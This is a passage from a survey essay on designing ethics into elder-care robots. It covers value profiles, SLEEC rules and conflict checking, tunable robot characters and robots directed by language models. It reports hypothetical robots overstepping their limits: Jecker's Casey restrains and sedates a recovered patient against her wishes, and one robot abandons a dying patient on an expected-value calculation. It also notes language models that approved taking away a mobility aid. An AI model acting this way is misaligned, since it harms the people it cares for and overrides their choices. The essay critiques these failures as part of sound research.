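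3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form the robot can process.
4. When the robot arrives, the user works through the scenarios, probably on a text screen, and the robot builds a profile of how he or she ranks the values.

The robot then applies the profile to new cases. A user who ranks autonomy high and worries little about accidents will get less obtrusive checks than one with the opposite priorities. The robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user rates its decisions, and the user can override the robot at any time. The robot also reports regularly on whether it is working properly and switches itself off if it has a serious safety problem. If the user lives alone, switching off is safe only if the robot alerts another person first.

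Misselhorn doesn't specify how the robot should calculate the profile, but it could use simple arithmetic. Let *h* be the weight of a user's health and *p* the weight of her privacy. Suppose that reporting her condition constantly scores +1 for health and −2 for privacy. If she refuses it, then *h* < 2*p*. Suppose that switching on a camera after a fall scores +3 for health and −1 for privacy. If she accepts it, then 3*h* > *p*. Her answers imply that *h* is between *p*/3 and 2*p*, and each new scenario can narrow the range.

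Her answers may also contradict each other. If she would send her blood pressure to her doctor but not to her daughter, and the robot gives both acts the same scores, no pair of weights fits what she said. The robot needs another feature that records who receives the information. GenEth handled contradictions in ethicists' verdicts by asking for a new feature, and a robot could likewise ask its user for one.

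People's choices on a screen may not match what they want later. Misselhorn acknowledges that people might judge a scenario differently if it concerned them rather than others, and leaves this to empirical research. Someone who tells the robot at setup never to call for help might also change his mind once he is lying on the floor.

Misselhorn's design and the Attentive framework could treat Louis differently. If he ranked privacy well above health, Misselhorn's robot might not tell his family about his falls. A robot with emergency help fixed as an intrinsic value would call somebody. Most of Draper and Sorell's participants wanted the robot to call, so Misselhorn's design gives Louis more control than they thought he should have.

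### The robot as a moral avatar

In her 2024 article, Misselhorn asks whether such a robot could be its user's "moral avatar", a flexible representation or extension of the user's moral character. She thinks it might protect users' autonomy better than human carers or relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views.

One objection is that people who hand moral decisions to a machine seem to give up part of their autonomy, which Immanuel Kant understood as choosing and acting on moral principles oneself. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only in situations where the user can't, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's own moral judgement. A critic might still prefer a robot that the user operates by remote control, but Misselhorn answers that such a robot couldn't remind anyone to take a medicine they were about to forget.

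The reply works best when the user has forgotten something or is unconscious. It is less clear what the robot should do when a user who is awake contradicts her own profile. Suppose a woman ranks health first and asks the robot to keep reminding her, because she knows she gets stubborn in the evening. That evening she tells it to stop. Misselhorn says that users must be able to correct the robot whenever it departs from their profile, but here it is following the profile. Misselhorn also wants users to be able to overrule the robot at any time, so the woman's order to stop would prevail, and the robot couldn't help her keep her resolution as she had asked.

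The term "moral character" also overstates what the robot can do. Misselhorn herself says that the robot would only follow given norms, without reflecting on or challenging them. A person's character includes the ability to realise that her priorities have been wrong. The robot can update its record after a user changes her priorities, but it can't help her rethink them as a friend might.

Misselhorn also answers Coeckelbergh, who argues that people who place great value on autonomy misunderstand care, because every caring relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. She finds this patronising towards people who want to decide for themselves. She adds that nobody should be forced to use a care robot and that such robots must not leave people isolated, since carers are some old people's only regular visitors.

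### Preferences shaped by hardship

A ranking may reflect what someone has learned to put up with. Misselhorn's worry about adaptive preferences, meaning preferences shaped by hardship, therefore applies to value profiles as well as to interviews. For example, a widow who has come to see herself as a burden might pick the option that troubles nobody in every scenario. Her profile would then rank privacy high and health low, and the robot would leave her alone more often, which may confirm her belief that she isn't worth bothering about.

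Misselhorn has researchers discuss people's answers with them, and relies on the capabilities to keep essential values on the list even if people have stopped asking for them. Both remedies apply while researchers are designing the robot. The widow creates her profile later, alone at a screen. Health will be on her list, but that makes no difference if she gives it almost no weight.

A stronger remedy would treat people as entitled to these capabilities and have the robot secure a minimum of each, however the user ranks them. Misselhorn's design would then be close to the Attentive framework and share its difficulty with fixed values that conflict. In a gentler remedy, someone would go through the profile with the widow and ask whether she would make the same choices if she knew that her daughter wanted to hear from her.

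Any remedy for adaptive preferences can become an excuse for overruling people. A man who has enjoyed solitude all his life might give exactly the same answers as the widow, and a relative who disliked his answers could call them adaptive. The man and the widow differ in how they came to their preferences, and perhaps in whether they would keep them after considering the alternatives, but a profile that contains only weights records neither difference.

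A robot that learns by observation is especially likely to make this mistake. The robot in the knock-or-enter scenario has learned from observation to place consent near the bottom of the woman's list and dignity last. After years of staff walking in, a resident may no longer object, and a robot watching her would conclude that she doesn't mind. Misselhorn prefers to ask people directly, partly because collecting data on their behaviour may already violate the privacy they value.

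The same problem may appear in the survey of the Attentive framework. Ten of the 12 older respondents said they were likely or very likely to use the robot, and a third would trust it inherently, compared with 13% of the younger ones. Poulsen and Burmeister take this as a good sign for the framework, but also worry that some older people may be desperate enough for care to accept a machine before seeing it work. A third of 12 is four people, so the sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

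Designers' attitudes also matter. *Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025), a study of designing robots with older adults, calls for more attention to how ageism and unequal power influence technology and how participatory methods can reduce the bias. This supports Misselhorn's focus groups, provided the people running them don't believe that old people should expect little.

### Dementia and changing values

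Misselhorn intends her robot for people who are physically frail and live at home but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. This excludes many of the people who might benefit from a care robot, including Brian Marquis in New Hampshire, whose robot already prompts him to eat and take his medicine. Someone who meets these conditions when setting up the robot at 75 may also develop dementia at 80. The robot's continued learning then becomes a risk. If a sociable man starts sending his visitors away, the robot will learn that he values solitude, even though he may be depressed or no longer recognise his friends.

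Poulsen and Burmeister include people with dementia. They cite evidence that personality and values can change as the disease progresses. Their affirmation process lets guardians and carers speak for the patient. Burmeister adds in a set of slides that the robot should take on more of the work of social interaction as the disease advances, so that the technology adapts to the person.

However, the sources the robot consults may disagree. Suppose a woman who always locked her door now leaves it open and greets everyone who comes in, even when she is undressed. Her son says she would once have been mortified. Poulsen and Burmeister don't say whether her present behaviour or her son's testimony should count for more. Repeating the affirmation process won't settle this, since the facts may not be in dispute. Somebody has to answer a moral question for the robot, which is whether her earlier wishes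 still have authority over her present ones.

How often the robot should check is a problem even with patients who don't have dementia. All four experts worried about how quickly it would adapt to new patients and to those who change their minds. The computer scientist thought that constant checking could make the robot "insufferable", and the computer ethicist feared that it would reorder its list too readily. One survey respondent said that values change with how a person feels at the time.

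A common way to update an estimate is to move it part of the way towards each new observation:

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × observed weight

If *α* is 0.5, a single bad evening moves the weight halfway to a new value. If *α* is 0.05, it takes 14 such evenings in a row to move it that far. Adjusting quickly can make the robot treat a passing mood as a change in values, while adjusting slowly can leave it following wishes the patient gave up two weeks ago. The designer could have the robot ask the patient about her priorities again after events that often change them, such as a bereavement or a hospital stay, and otherwise adjust slowly.

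### Relatives, staff and other residents

Misselhorn leaves relatives and carers out of the profile. She argues that people who need care should choose which values govern their surroundings as long as they can decide for themselves, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. But this seems to conflict with her normative individualism, which requires decisions to be justifiable to relatives and carers too. She reconciles the two by giving people in care special authority in cases that mainly affect them. Louis's falls may not be such a case, since his daughters-in-law had to look after him when he became ill.

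She also says the design isn't suitable for care homes. In the same article she argues that a driverless car shouldn't follow its owner's value profile, because it affects so many other people, and a robot shared by thirty residents raises a similar difficulty. Someone who ranks company first may want the robot to stay with her while another resident waits for help. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, one resident thought it fair to the others if the robot left during a therapy session to help someone else. Only caregivers and therapists mentioned efficiency as a value. A shared robot therefore needs a rule for dividing its time, which can't come from any single resident's ranking.

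Staff may also disagree with a resident's choices. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), which concerns robots in senior living communities, proposes that the robot ask a caregiver whenever a resident requests something outside her prescribed care. It also recommends that caregivers customise the robot themselves, for example by linking a trigger to an action, because they know each resident's needs. This keeps a human in charge of risky decisions but moves authority from the resident to the staff. A woman who ranks independence first might need a caregiver's permission to go out before the robot brings her coat. A compromise would be for the robot to ask staff only about requests that carry a serious risk or take help away from somebody else.

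The Attentive framework consults guardians and other carers about what a patient values, which is useful if they report her wishes honestly. The son who turns his mother's friends away would tell the robot that she values quiet, and he might believe it. In a household with no other carer, only his mother could contradict him, and she is grateful to him and rarely complains. The designer has to decide before delivery whether the robot should treat a relative's word as evidence of the patient's wishes or as an instruction that can override them, because a robot left to learn this from the household would learn it from the son.

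## Rules written for one setting, and models that judge case by case

Once a designer has decided how far a robot should trust a relative's word, she can implement that decision by writing rules for one setting and spelling out the exceptions. Or she can build a robot that judges each situation as it arises, for instance by comparing it with earlier cases or by using a language model. Both robots respond to context, but with local rules people do most of the judging before the robot is in use, while the other designs leave more of it to the software.

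### From principles to local rules

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a method for deriving rules for one machine with one job. They call the results SLEEC rules, because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It can talk, watch the user through cameras, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. The method has five stages:

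1. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers choose the principles that matter for the job. They start from Ross's seven duties and add others from law, professional codes and local custom. For dressing, the list includes autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm.
2. They find something concrete to stand in for each principle and match it to what the robot can do. The user's assent stands in for autonomy, for example, and voice recognition lets the robot obtain it. This produces simple first rules, such as opening the curtains when the user asks.
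3. They look for ways in which each rule could threaten another principle. Open curtains threaten privacy.
4. They decide which principle matters more in this setting and add an "unless" clause, which they call a defeater.
5. They record how the new rule affects each principle and check it for fresh problems. If they find any, they return to the third stage.

The curtain rule went round this loop twice and ended with three parts:

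- If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them.
- If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why.
- If she is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them after all.

The second part gives up some autonomy for the sake of privacy. The third gives up privacy because the refusal itself might harm her.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, run rules of this kind on robots. The robot follows the last clause whose condition is true, so the order of the clauses matters. Swapping the two exceptions would change the outcome for one of the four possible users, the one who meets both conditions.

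| The user who asks | Distress clause last, as written | Undressed clause last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dressed and calm | Open | Open |
| Dressed and highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open | Keep closed |

The order of the clauses therefore ranks the values, but only for this request. The same team could put privacy last in a rule about visitors. This lets the method take account of context without a general ranking. Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave their principles unranked because they think the importance of each depends on where the robot works.

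The rule is still the same for every user. The robot refuses a woman who calmly says she doesn't mind being seen, but opens the curtains for one who screams. The team could add a clause for people who don't mind, but somebody would have to anticipate that case.

Another of the team's examples shows how easily a rule can omit a relevant circumstance. One rule has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user, unless she lives on the third floor or above, where presumably nobody can see in. The rule about opening the curtains has no such exception. On the fifth floor, the robot could therefore dress her with the curtains open, but if they were closed and she asked the robot to open them, it would refuse until she was dressed or became very upset.

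Townsend and colleagues accept that they can never be sure they have found every defeater. They borrow the idea of a hedged principle from philosophy and advise stopping when further work no longer adds confidence. They also do not claim that a set of rules about privacy captures everything privacy involves.

The method also suits conflicts over medicine. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) write rules with defeaters for a care robot that must weigh a person's autonomy against harm. The robot's action depends on whether the medicine is critical and how urgently the person needs it.

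### Checking the rules for conflicts and gaps

Rules that look sensible one at a time can clash when events coincide. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules an exact logical form so that standard reasoning software can apply them, but notes that the whole system still needs an ethical review. Software can also search rules in this form for mistakes.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that looks for four kinds of fault. Rules conflict if the robot can't obey them all in some situation. A rule is redundant if other rules already require the same thing. A set of rules is too restrictive if it stops the robot doing its job, and insufficient if it allows something the team wanted to prevent. To find such a gap, the team describes the unwanted event, and the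 tool searches for a sequence of events that includes it but breaks no rule. The team must fix conflicts first, because a conflict can hide a gap. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the search leaves out any situation in which the rules already contradict each other.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including the dressing robot and a home-care robot. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, but the tool still found 20 conflicts, eight redundant rules, two cases of excessive restriction and 38 gaps, with at least one gap in every system. It took less than a minute to check each system. For the dressing robot, which had 31 rules with 39 defeaters, the tool found one conflict and one real gap, and raised three false alarms.

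Adding a rule made up 60% of the writers' changes, so checking tends to make a rule set longer. The tool also finds a gap only if somebody has described the event to be prevented. In one discussion, the software could show that the rules allowed patients to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health, but the writers had to decide whether that was bad.

### A fall, a fire and an unconscious person

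*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of mistake in rules for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot helps a person with mild mental and physical impairments cook at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

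Suppose Louis falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The first rule requires the robot to call by the end of the third minute, but the second forbids it to call until the end of the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues propose cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, because even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot still has a minute in which it may call.

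But the shorter ban applies to every fall, so Louis's refusal now binds the robot for only a minute even when nothing is burning. After that, the rules neither require a call nor forbid one. An exception for smoke alarms would have solved the problem without weakening his refusal in ordinary falls. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the finished robot does give the alarm priority over the ban, which makes the shorter ban look unnecessary. A checker's proof that a repair removes a conflict doesn't show whether a narrower repair would have been enough.

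The other mistake is more dangerous. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help when it was most needed. Nobody had listed unconsciousness as a circumstance, and the robot would have treated silence as refusal. A second checking tool caught this because the robot's stated purposes included getting help for an unresponsive person on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban to responsive people. The robot then needed a new way to tell whether someone was responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

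This generally happens when a robot meets a circumstance its rules don't list. It doesn't detect the omission, so it applies whichever clause matches what it can detect, or the default if no exception matches. The corrected rule still leaves such cases. For example, a woman who has had a stroke may follow the robot with her eyes but be unable to speak. If the robot counts eye movement as a response, it will again mistake silence for refusal.

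Other software checks whether a robot's design obeys the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call for help came after five minutes instead of four. The engineers could then correct the design before a real user fell.

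### Enforcing rules during use

Local rules can be changed after the robot is delivered. De Sanctis and colleagues put the rules in a separate program that monitors the robot's situation and sends the robot the action the rules require. An operator can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot.

Their robot helps patients with diabetes exercise in a rehabilitation centre, and it responds much as a human trainer might. If a patient stops exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If he has done too few repetitions, it encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he is and what he would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

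In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the program always selected the act that the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The researchers supplied those conditions directly, so the test didn't cover mistakes in perception. If a robot judges each of three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). In the remaining cases, it may apply a correct rule to the wrong situation.

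The test also doesn't show whether the rules are good. The four academics who reviewed them were all from computing and had all published on SLEEC methods, and no patient or nurse took part. Even these four disagreed about the reason for a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. One thought it reflected a legal requirement, while two thought it protected autonomy. The robot does the same thing in either case, but the reason matters to anyone who later wants to add an exception.

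Many conditions are also matters of degree. "Highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, and a person in a dressing gown is partly dressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to some degree between 0 and 1. This describes distress better than a yes or no, but someone still has to choose the degree of distress at which the robot opens the curtains.

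### Care values as numbers in a navigation program

Some local rules are expressed as technical constraints on a robot rather than as sentences. Landuyt worked with a robotics company to apply van Wynsberghe's care-centred method to how a TIAGo robot moves among people. He first interviewed 19 robotics engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups interpreted the same care values differently. Asking them to agree on a list of values would have hidden these differences. He therefore built a hierarchy that leads from each value down to technical constraints on the robot's movement, so that both groups could see how a value such as "attentiveness" would affect the robot's behaviour.

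Landuyt then found that van Wynsberghe's method skips the stage at which engineers write the software, although they make many moral choices there. A navigation program typically compares possible paths by adding up penalties, and the engineers set the size of each penalty. Suppose a program adds a path's duration in seconds to *w* times a score for how closely the robot passes people. A direct path takes 10 seconds and has a closeness score of 4, and a detour takes 16 seconds and has a score of 1. The totals are

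direct path: 10 + 4*w*

detour: 16 + *w*

and they are equal when *w* is 2. If an engineer sets *w* at 1, the robot brushes past a resident with a walking frame, and if she sets it at 3, it goes round him. Both settings are compatible with "respect personal space". Landuyt wants engineers to record such choices as ethical decisions, so that they don't slip in as defaults.

In the last phase, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared the robot's behaviour in different scenarios, and they judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting. This is direct evidence that a single value of *w* would not suit every building, though it comes from one company and one navigation program. A hospital and a nursing home could use the same hierarchy of values with different numbers at its lowest level.

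### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur leave more to the robot's judgement in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. They argue that writing new rules for every facility would cost too much, and that a robot that learned only from its surroundings might learn to behave badly. Their simulated medication robot therefore starts with rules but is allowed to depart from them.

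It has two rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. When that happens, it can alert a care worker, record the missed dose without raising an alarm, or remind the resident again. It chooses in four steps:

1. It checks each act against the rules.
2. It estimates how the act would affect the resident's autonomy and wellbeing. Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy, recording a missed dose 0.5, and reporting it −0.7. Each further reminder costs a little more than the last.
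3. It finds the three most similar situations in a library of cases, which contains the opinions of a practitioner with more than ten years' experience of elder care.
4. It bends a rule only if the library supports doing so and the result lies within the limits of its character.

The robot's character consists of three settings: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. A care home could adjust these settings without changing the rules or the library.

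The researchers tested four characters with the same resident, who kept postponing and acknowledging reminders but never took the medicine. The researchers varied the importance of the medicine and the number of doses he had already missed. If the medicine was insulin, every character alerted a care worker as soon as he first failed to take it after acknowledging the reminder. Every character also did this for blood-pressure medicine if he had already missed two doses. The characters differed most over a painkiller.

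| Robot's character | Painkiller, no earlier doses missed | Painkiller, two doses missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding him | Keeps reminding him |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds him again, then records it | Reminds him again, then records it |
| Moderate in all three respects | Reminds him again, then records it | Keeps reminding him |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds him again, then alerts a care worker | Alerts a care worker at once |

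A manager who chose the first character to protect residents' autonomy would be surprised to get a robot that nagged endlessly, because recording the missed dose and leaving the man alone counted as too risky. The researchers concede that this isn't ideal but call it predictable, since it is in character. It may be predictable to somebody who knows how the three settings interact, but the label alone would mislead most buyers.

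Two ethicists rated each robot in each of the six cases from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and the only one below 3 was for the moderate robot's repeated requests about the painkiller. But the ethicists were asked to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating can mean that an act suited the character. One ethicist marked down both robots that favoured autonomy because they alerted a care worker about the blood-pressure medicine, arguing that such robots should have put autonomy above the practitioner's opinion.

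The settings can't produce every behavior a care home might want. Ramanayake and Nallur note that no combination would make the robot report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed dose of blood-pressure medicine. A hospice, which puts comfort first, might want that, and its staff would have to edit the library to get it. Editing it is easier than retraining a neural network, since the robot can identify the cases behind each decision, but it brings back some of the work of writing local exceptions.

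### Agent, deed and consequence

Respess and colleagues propose another way for Sava, their humanoid robot, to judge cases: the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. It combines three things that people consider when they judge behaviour, which are the agent's character or intentions, the act itself, and its results. These correspond roughly to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. A simple version rates each from 1 to 5 and adds the weighted ratings, as in the calculation for the fourth glass of wine.

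A robot might have promised a woman not to tell her daughter that she has skipped her tablets. Telling the daughter might score 3 for agent, 5 for consequence and only 1 for deed, because it breaks the promise. Keeping quiet might score 3 for agent, 2 for consequence and 5 for deed. With equal weights, keeping quiet wins by 10 to 9. If consequences count double, telling wins by 14 to 12.

The model shows what the robot has considered, and people with different moral theories can use it with different weights. It doesn't supply the weights, or a reason for scoring this broken promise 1 rather than 2. Another part of the robot has to suggest the acts. Because the scores are added, a good enough result can make up for any deed, however bad, which fits poorly with the duty-based part of the model. To rule out some deeds altogether, a designer would have to add a separate rule.

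### Robots directed by language models

A language model can take account of circumstances that nobody listed, because its input is an ordinary description or picture of the scene. Its designers can guide it with a "constitution", a written list of principles that it uses to judge whether an act is acceptable.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model described what a robot could see, another suggested tasks, and a constitution inspired by Asimov's laws filtered the suggestions. Over seven months, the system directed up to 20 robots at once in office buildings and collected 77,000 trials. Its safety rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. Avoiding people is sensible for an office robot, but a care robot could not follow that rule because its job is to help them.

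In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of undesirable situations generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also had models write constitutions from such data and amend the rules to make them more nuanced, which resembles adding "unless" clauses automatically. With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time. That was better than with no constitution or one written by people, but nearly one judgement in six still differed from people's.

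Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models moves further from rules. It largely replaces standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Tests in household and care settings have exposed serious failures. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly approved an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. A SLEEC team that included one wheelchair user would probably have ruled this out at its first meeting. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested models in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 hazards and found that they often failed to deal with risks that arose as they worked. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they then often failed to finish the task. In *Butter-Bench*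 (2025), models controlled a wheeled robot on errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what a robot could do at the end of 2026. The mobility-aid result still shows that a model trained on a great deal of text about wheelchairs can fail to treat one as something its user can't do without.

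A safety test would not detect some failures. In the pilot study with Sava, many of the older adults and family caregivers worried that a robot might talk to people in a patronising or childish way. Even if a constitution requires respect, the model still has to find the right tone for each person.

### Coverage, predictability, checking and error

| | Local rules with exceptions | Judgement by character, cases or a language model |
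| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Situations that the writers foresaw, and a default act for the rest | Any situation the software can describe, with no guarantee that it judges well |
| Predictability | High, if the robot perceives the situation correctly | Moderate for Ramanayake and Nallur's robot, lower for a language model |
| Ease of checking | Software can search all the rules for conflicts and for gaps somebody has described | People can test a sample of cases, and a case library shows which examples mattered |
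| Typical error | The robot applies a rule where its purpose fails | The robot overlooks or misjudges something that a person would find obvious |

How much a set of rules can cover depends less on computing speed than on what its writers can foresee and agree on. De Sanctis and colleagues found that the time needed to evaluate rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of around 300 clauses still took less than a third of a second.

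Predictability matters for its own sake where patients depend on the robot. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot that has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it but could not then reach its charging station. If it predicts other emergencies later, a calculation of expected benefit may favour recharging. Suppose each rescue counts as 1, and leaving now would let the robot attempt two later rescues, each with a 70% chance of being needed and succeeding. Leaving then scores 1.4 and staying scores 1, so the robot leaves and lets the patient die. Baum and colleagues argue that people who saw this would stop trusting the robot, even if the calculation was correct. They want explicit constraints, fixed in advance, that nobody can remove by adjusting the scores.

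Their argument supports having a few firm rules more than writing a rule for everything. A rule against abandoning a patient during an emergency doesn't help a robot decide how to speak to her afterwards. A designer could use SLEEC rules for the acts that matter most and a language model for the conversation, or use the model to judge whether the user is "highly distressed" and a rule to determine whether the robot opens the curtains. In the second arrangement, the rule can still be checked, but applying it depends on the model's judgement of distress. If the model mistook a deaf woman's loud voice for distress, the robot would open the curtains while she was undressed, and the rule checker would not detect the mistake.

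Errors in a fixed rule also spread differently from errors in a language model. If a rule forbids calling help for unconscious people, every robot with that rule will fail in the same way, but engineers can find the clause and correct it in all of them. A language model may handle most of these cases well but fail in a few because of an odd phrase or a poor camera angle. Those failures would be harder to reproduce, and after retraining the model, engineers would have to retest the cases it used to get right.

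## What should be hard-coded in healthcare, and what a machine should not decide

A care robot can apply its principles exactly as its designer intended and still treat a patient badly. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2019) gives an invented example in *Carebots for Eldercare*. Marsha is 79 and has come home from hospital after pneumonia. She is delirious, incontinent and unsteady on her feet, so she can't look after herself. Her robot, Casey, is programmed to promote utility and safety. A week later her delirium clears, but Casey can't detect this.

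Marsha refuses a diaper change and says she wants to use the toilet. Casey can't let her walk there on her own, because she might fall, so it restrains her. The restraints upset her, and Casey is also supposed to minimise distress, so it switches to a benzodiazepine, a sedative that stops people forming memories. By that measure the memory loss is a further advantage, since Marsha won't be distressed later by something she can't recall.

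### Fact, value and ranking

Casey has no information about Marsha's recovery, has no value that covers her control over her own body, and ranks its other values badly. Jecker traces the sedation to plain utilitarianism and the restraints to a precautionary principle, which maximises utility but gives extra weight to avoiding harm.

Even with better principles, Casey would not have detected that Marsha's delirium had cleared. Under the principle from MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal stands, but Casey would still have classified her as delirious and overruled her. A principle could at least have required Casey to find someone who could tell, for instance by having a nurse reassess her every day and before any use of force.

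The missing value is easier to supply. Jecker adds the constraint that the robot must respect human dignity, which she defines as reasonable support for a minimum level of certain capabilities. Her list, like Misselhorn's, includes bodily integrity and the use of one's mind, so the constraint rules out the restraints and the drug. It would probably have ruled them out even if Marsha had still been delirious, because a confused woman who needs the toilet still has a body and a memory to protect. Casey's treatment of her would therefore have been wrong even on the day she came home, and the undetected fact matters less than it first seems to.

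The ranking explains why Jecker makes dignity a constraint instead of adding it to the sum. Suppose preventing a fall is worth 6 points and the loss of dignity subtracts 4. Restraining Marsha scores 2, so Casey restrains her. If the designer doubles the penalty to 8, restraint scores −2 and Casey leaves her free. But if a wet floor raises the value of preventing a fall to 9, restraint scores 1 and Casey restrains her again. If dignity is a constraint, Casey may not restrain her, however high the risk of a fall.

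A constraint can also be too strict. In the 2019 collection by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons imagine a robot that pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a speeding car. A ban on all physical force would forbid that too. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for overriding a principle distinguish the two cases, because the robot that pushes the child has no better alternative, whereas Casey could have walked to the bathroom with her or called somebody who could.

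The sedation also rests on a factual mistake. Benzodiazepines make old people more likely to fall and can cause delirium, so the drug was a poor choice even if safety was the robot's only goal. A designer who had consulted a geriatrician could have prevented this part of the disaster without adding another value to Casey's list.

In Jecker's second version of the story, Casey orders another robot to help Marsha walk and use the toilet during the day, and asks her to agree to diapers at night. She agrees, and posts a glowing review of the software update. Jecker credits respect for dignity, but the new Casey also learns from data, negotiates, and can send for a second robot. With that robot to steady her, Marsha could have walked to the toilet in reasonable safety, so even the old principles might have allowed it.

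### Safe machines or moral machines

Some critics would say that the mistake was to let a robot make this decision at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that healthcare needs safe robots, not artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason morally without real-time human input. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

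1. A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it.
2. If the worry is that robots will hurt people, engineers can add safety features or restrict where people use the robots, as they do with other dangerous machines.
3. If the aim is something more than safety, its supporters have to say what it is, and they have no agreed standard for telling a morally good robot from a bad one.
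4. Until they offer better reasons, nobody should sell robots that are supposed to reason ethically.

A therapy dog in a nursing home illustrates the first step. It needs training not to bite, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Another example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator decides what to do. For the second step, van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lifts have door sensors, lawn mowers have blade guards, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries.

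Supporters of moral machines say that robots need ethics because they are becoming too complex to predict, and also that ethics will lead the public to trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is odd to expect people to trust a machine they cannot predict. They add that if robots did become good at moral reasoning, people who relied on them might lose the skill.

Fabio Fossa replies with a story set a century from now. An illness has made a woman very weak but has not affected her judgement. A robot feeds her and gives her water. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot goes on feeding her. The robot is safe in the sense that it never physically injures her, but most people would think it was wronging her.

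The story shows that a safe robot can act wrongly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, since they say that ethics is more than safety. The story doesn't show that the robot has to reason about ethics, because a designer could give it the rule "stop if she refuses". Alejandro Rosas thinks that an implicit agent of this kind is generally enough in healthcare, where the set of moral rules is manageable and the patient's needs are facts that a robot can detect. He makes an exception for a robot that is supposed to make a patient feel cared for as a friend would, because it may have to adjust to the patient's feelings in so many situations that it needs some moral reasoning of its own.

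How far Rosas's point applies depends on how narrow the task is. A refused meal, like a refused tablet, can have many causes, so feeding is less narrow than it looks. Fossa's patient has thought about her decision, but another woman might be delirious or find the soup too hot. Telling these cases apart requires the kind of judgement that the narrow rule was meant to make unnecessary.

Fossa also questions the example of Corti, which isn't an autonomous machine because it only helps an operator who still does the job. If engineers fully automate a task that calls for moral judgement when a person does it, they hand over the moral part too, whether or not they have planned for it. Misselhorn likewise thinks that a care system working without constant human supervision needs some capacity for moral decisions. On this view the therapy dog is a poor comparison, because a handler takes it home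 at the end of the visit, whereas Casey was alone with Marsha for a week.

In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan defend moral machines in a more limited form. They distinguish explicit ethical agents that handle moral problems in one domain from those that can handle them anywhere, and think engineers could already build simple agents of the first kind. Their example is a driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller number. Like the Andersons, they think people can agree on enough without sharing an ethical theory. They conclude that the useful question is which moral machines to build, for which settings and purposes.

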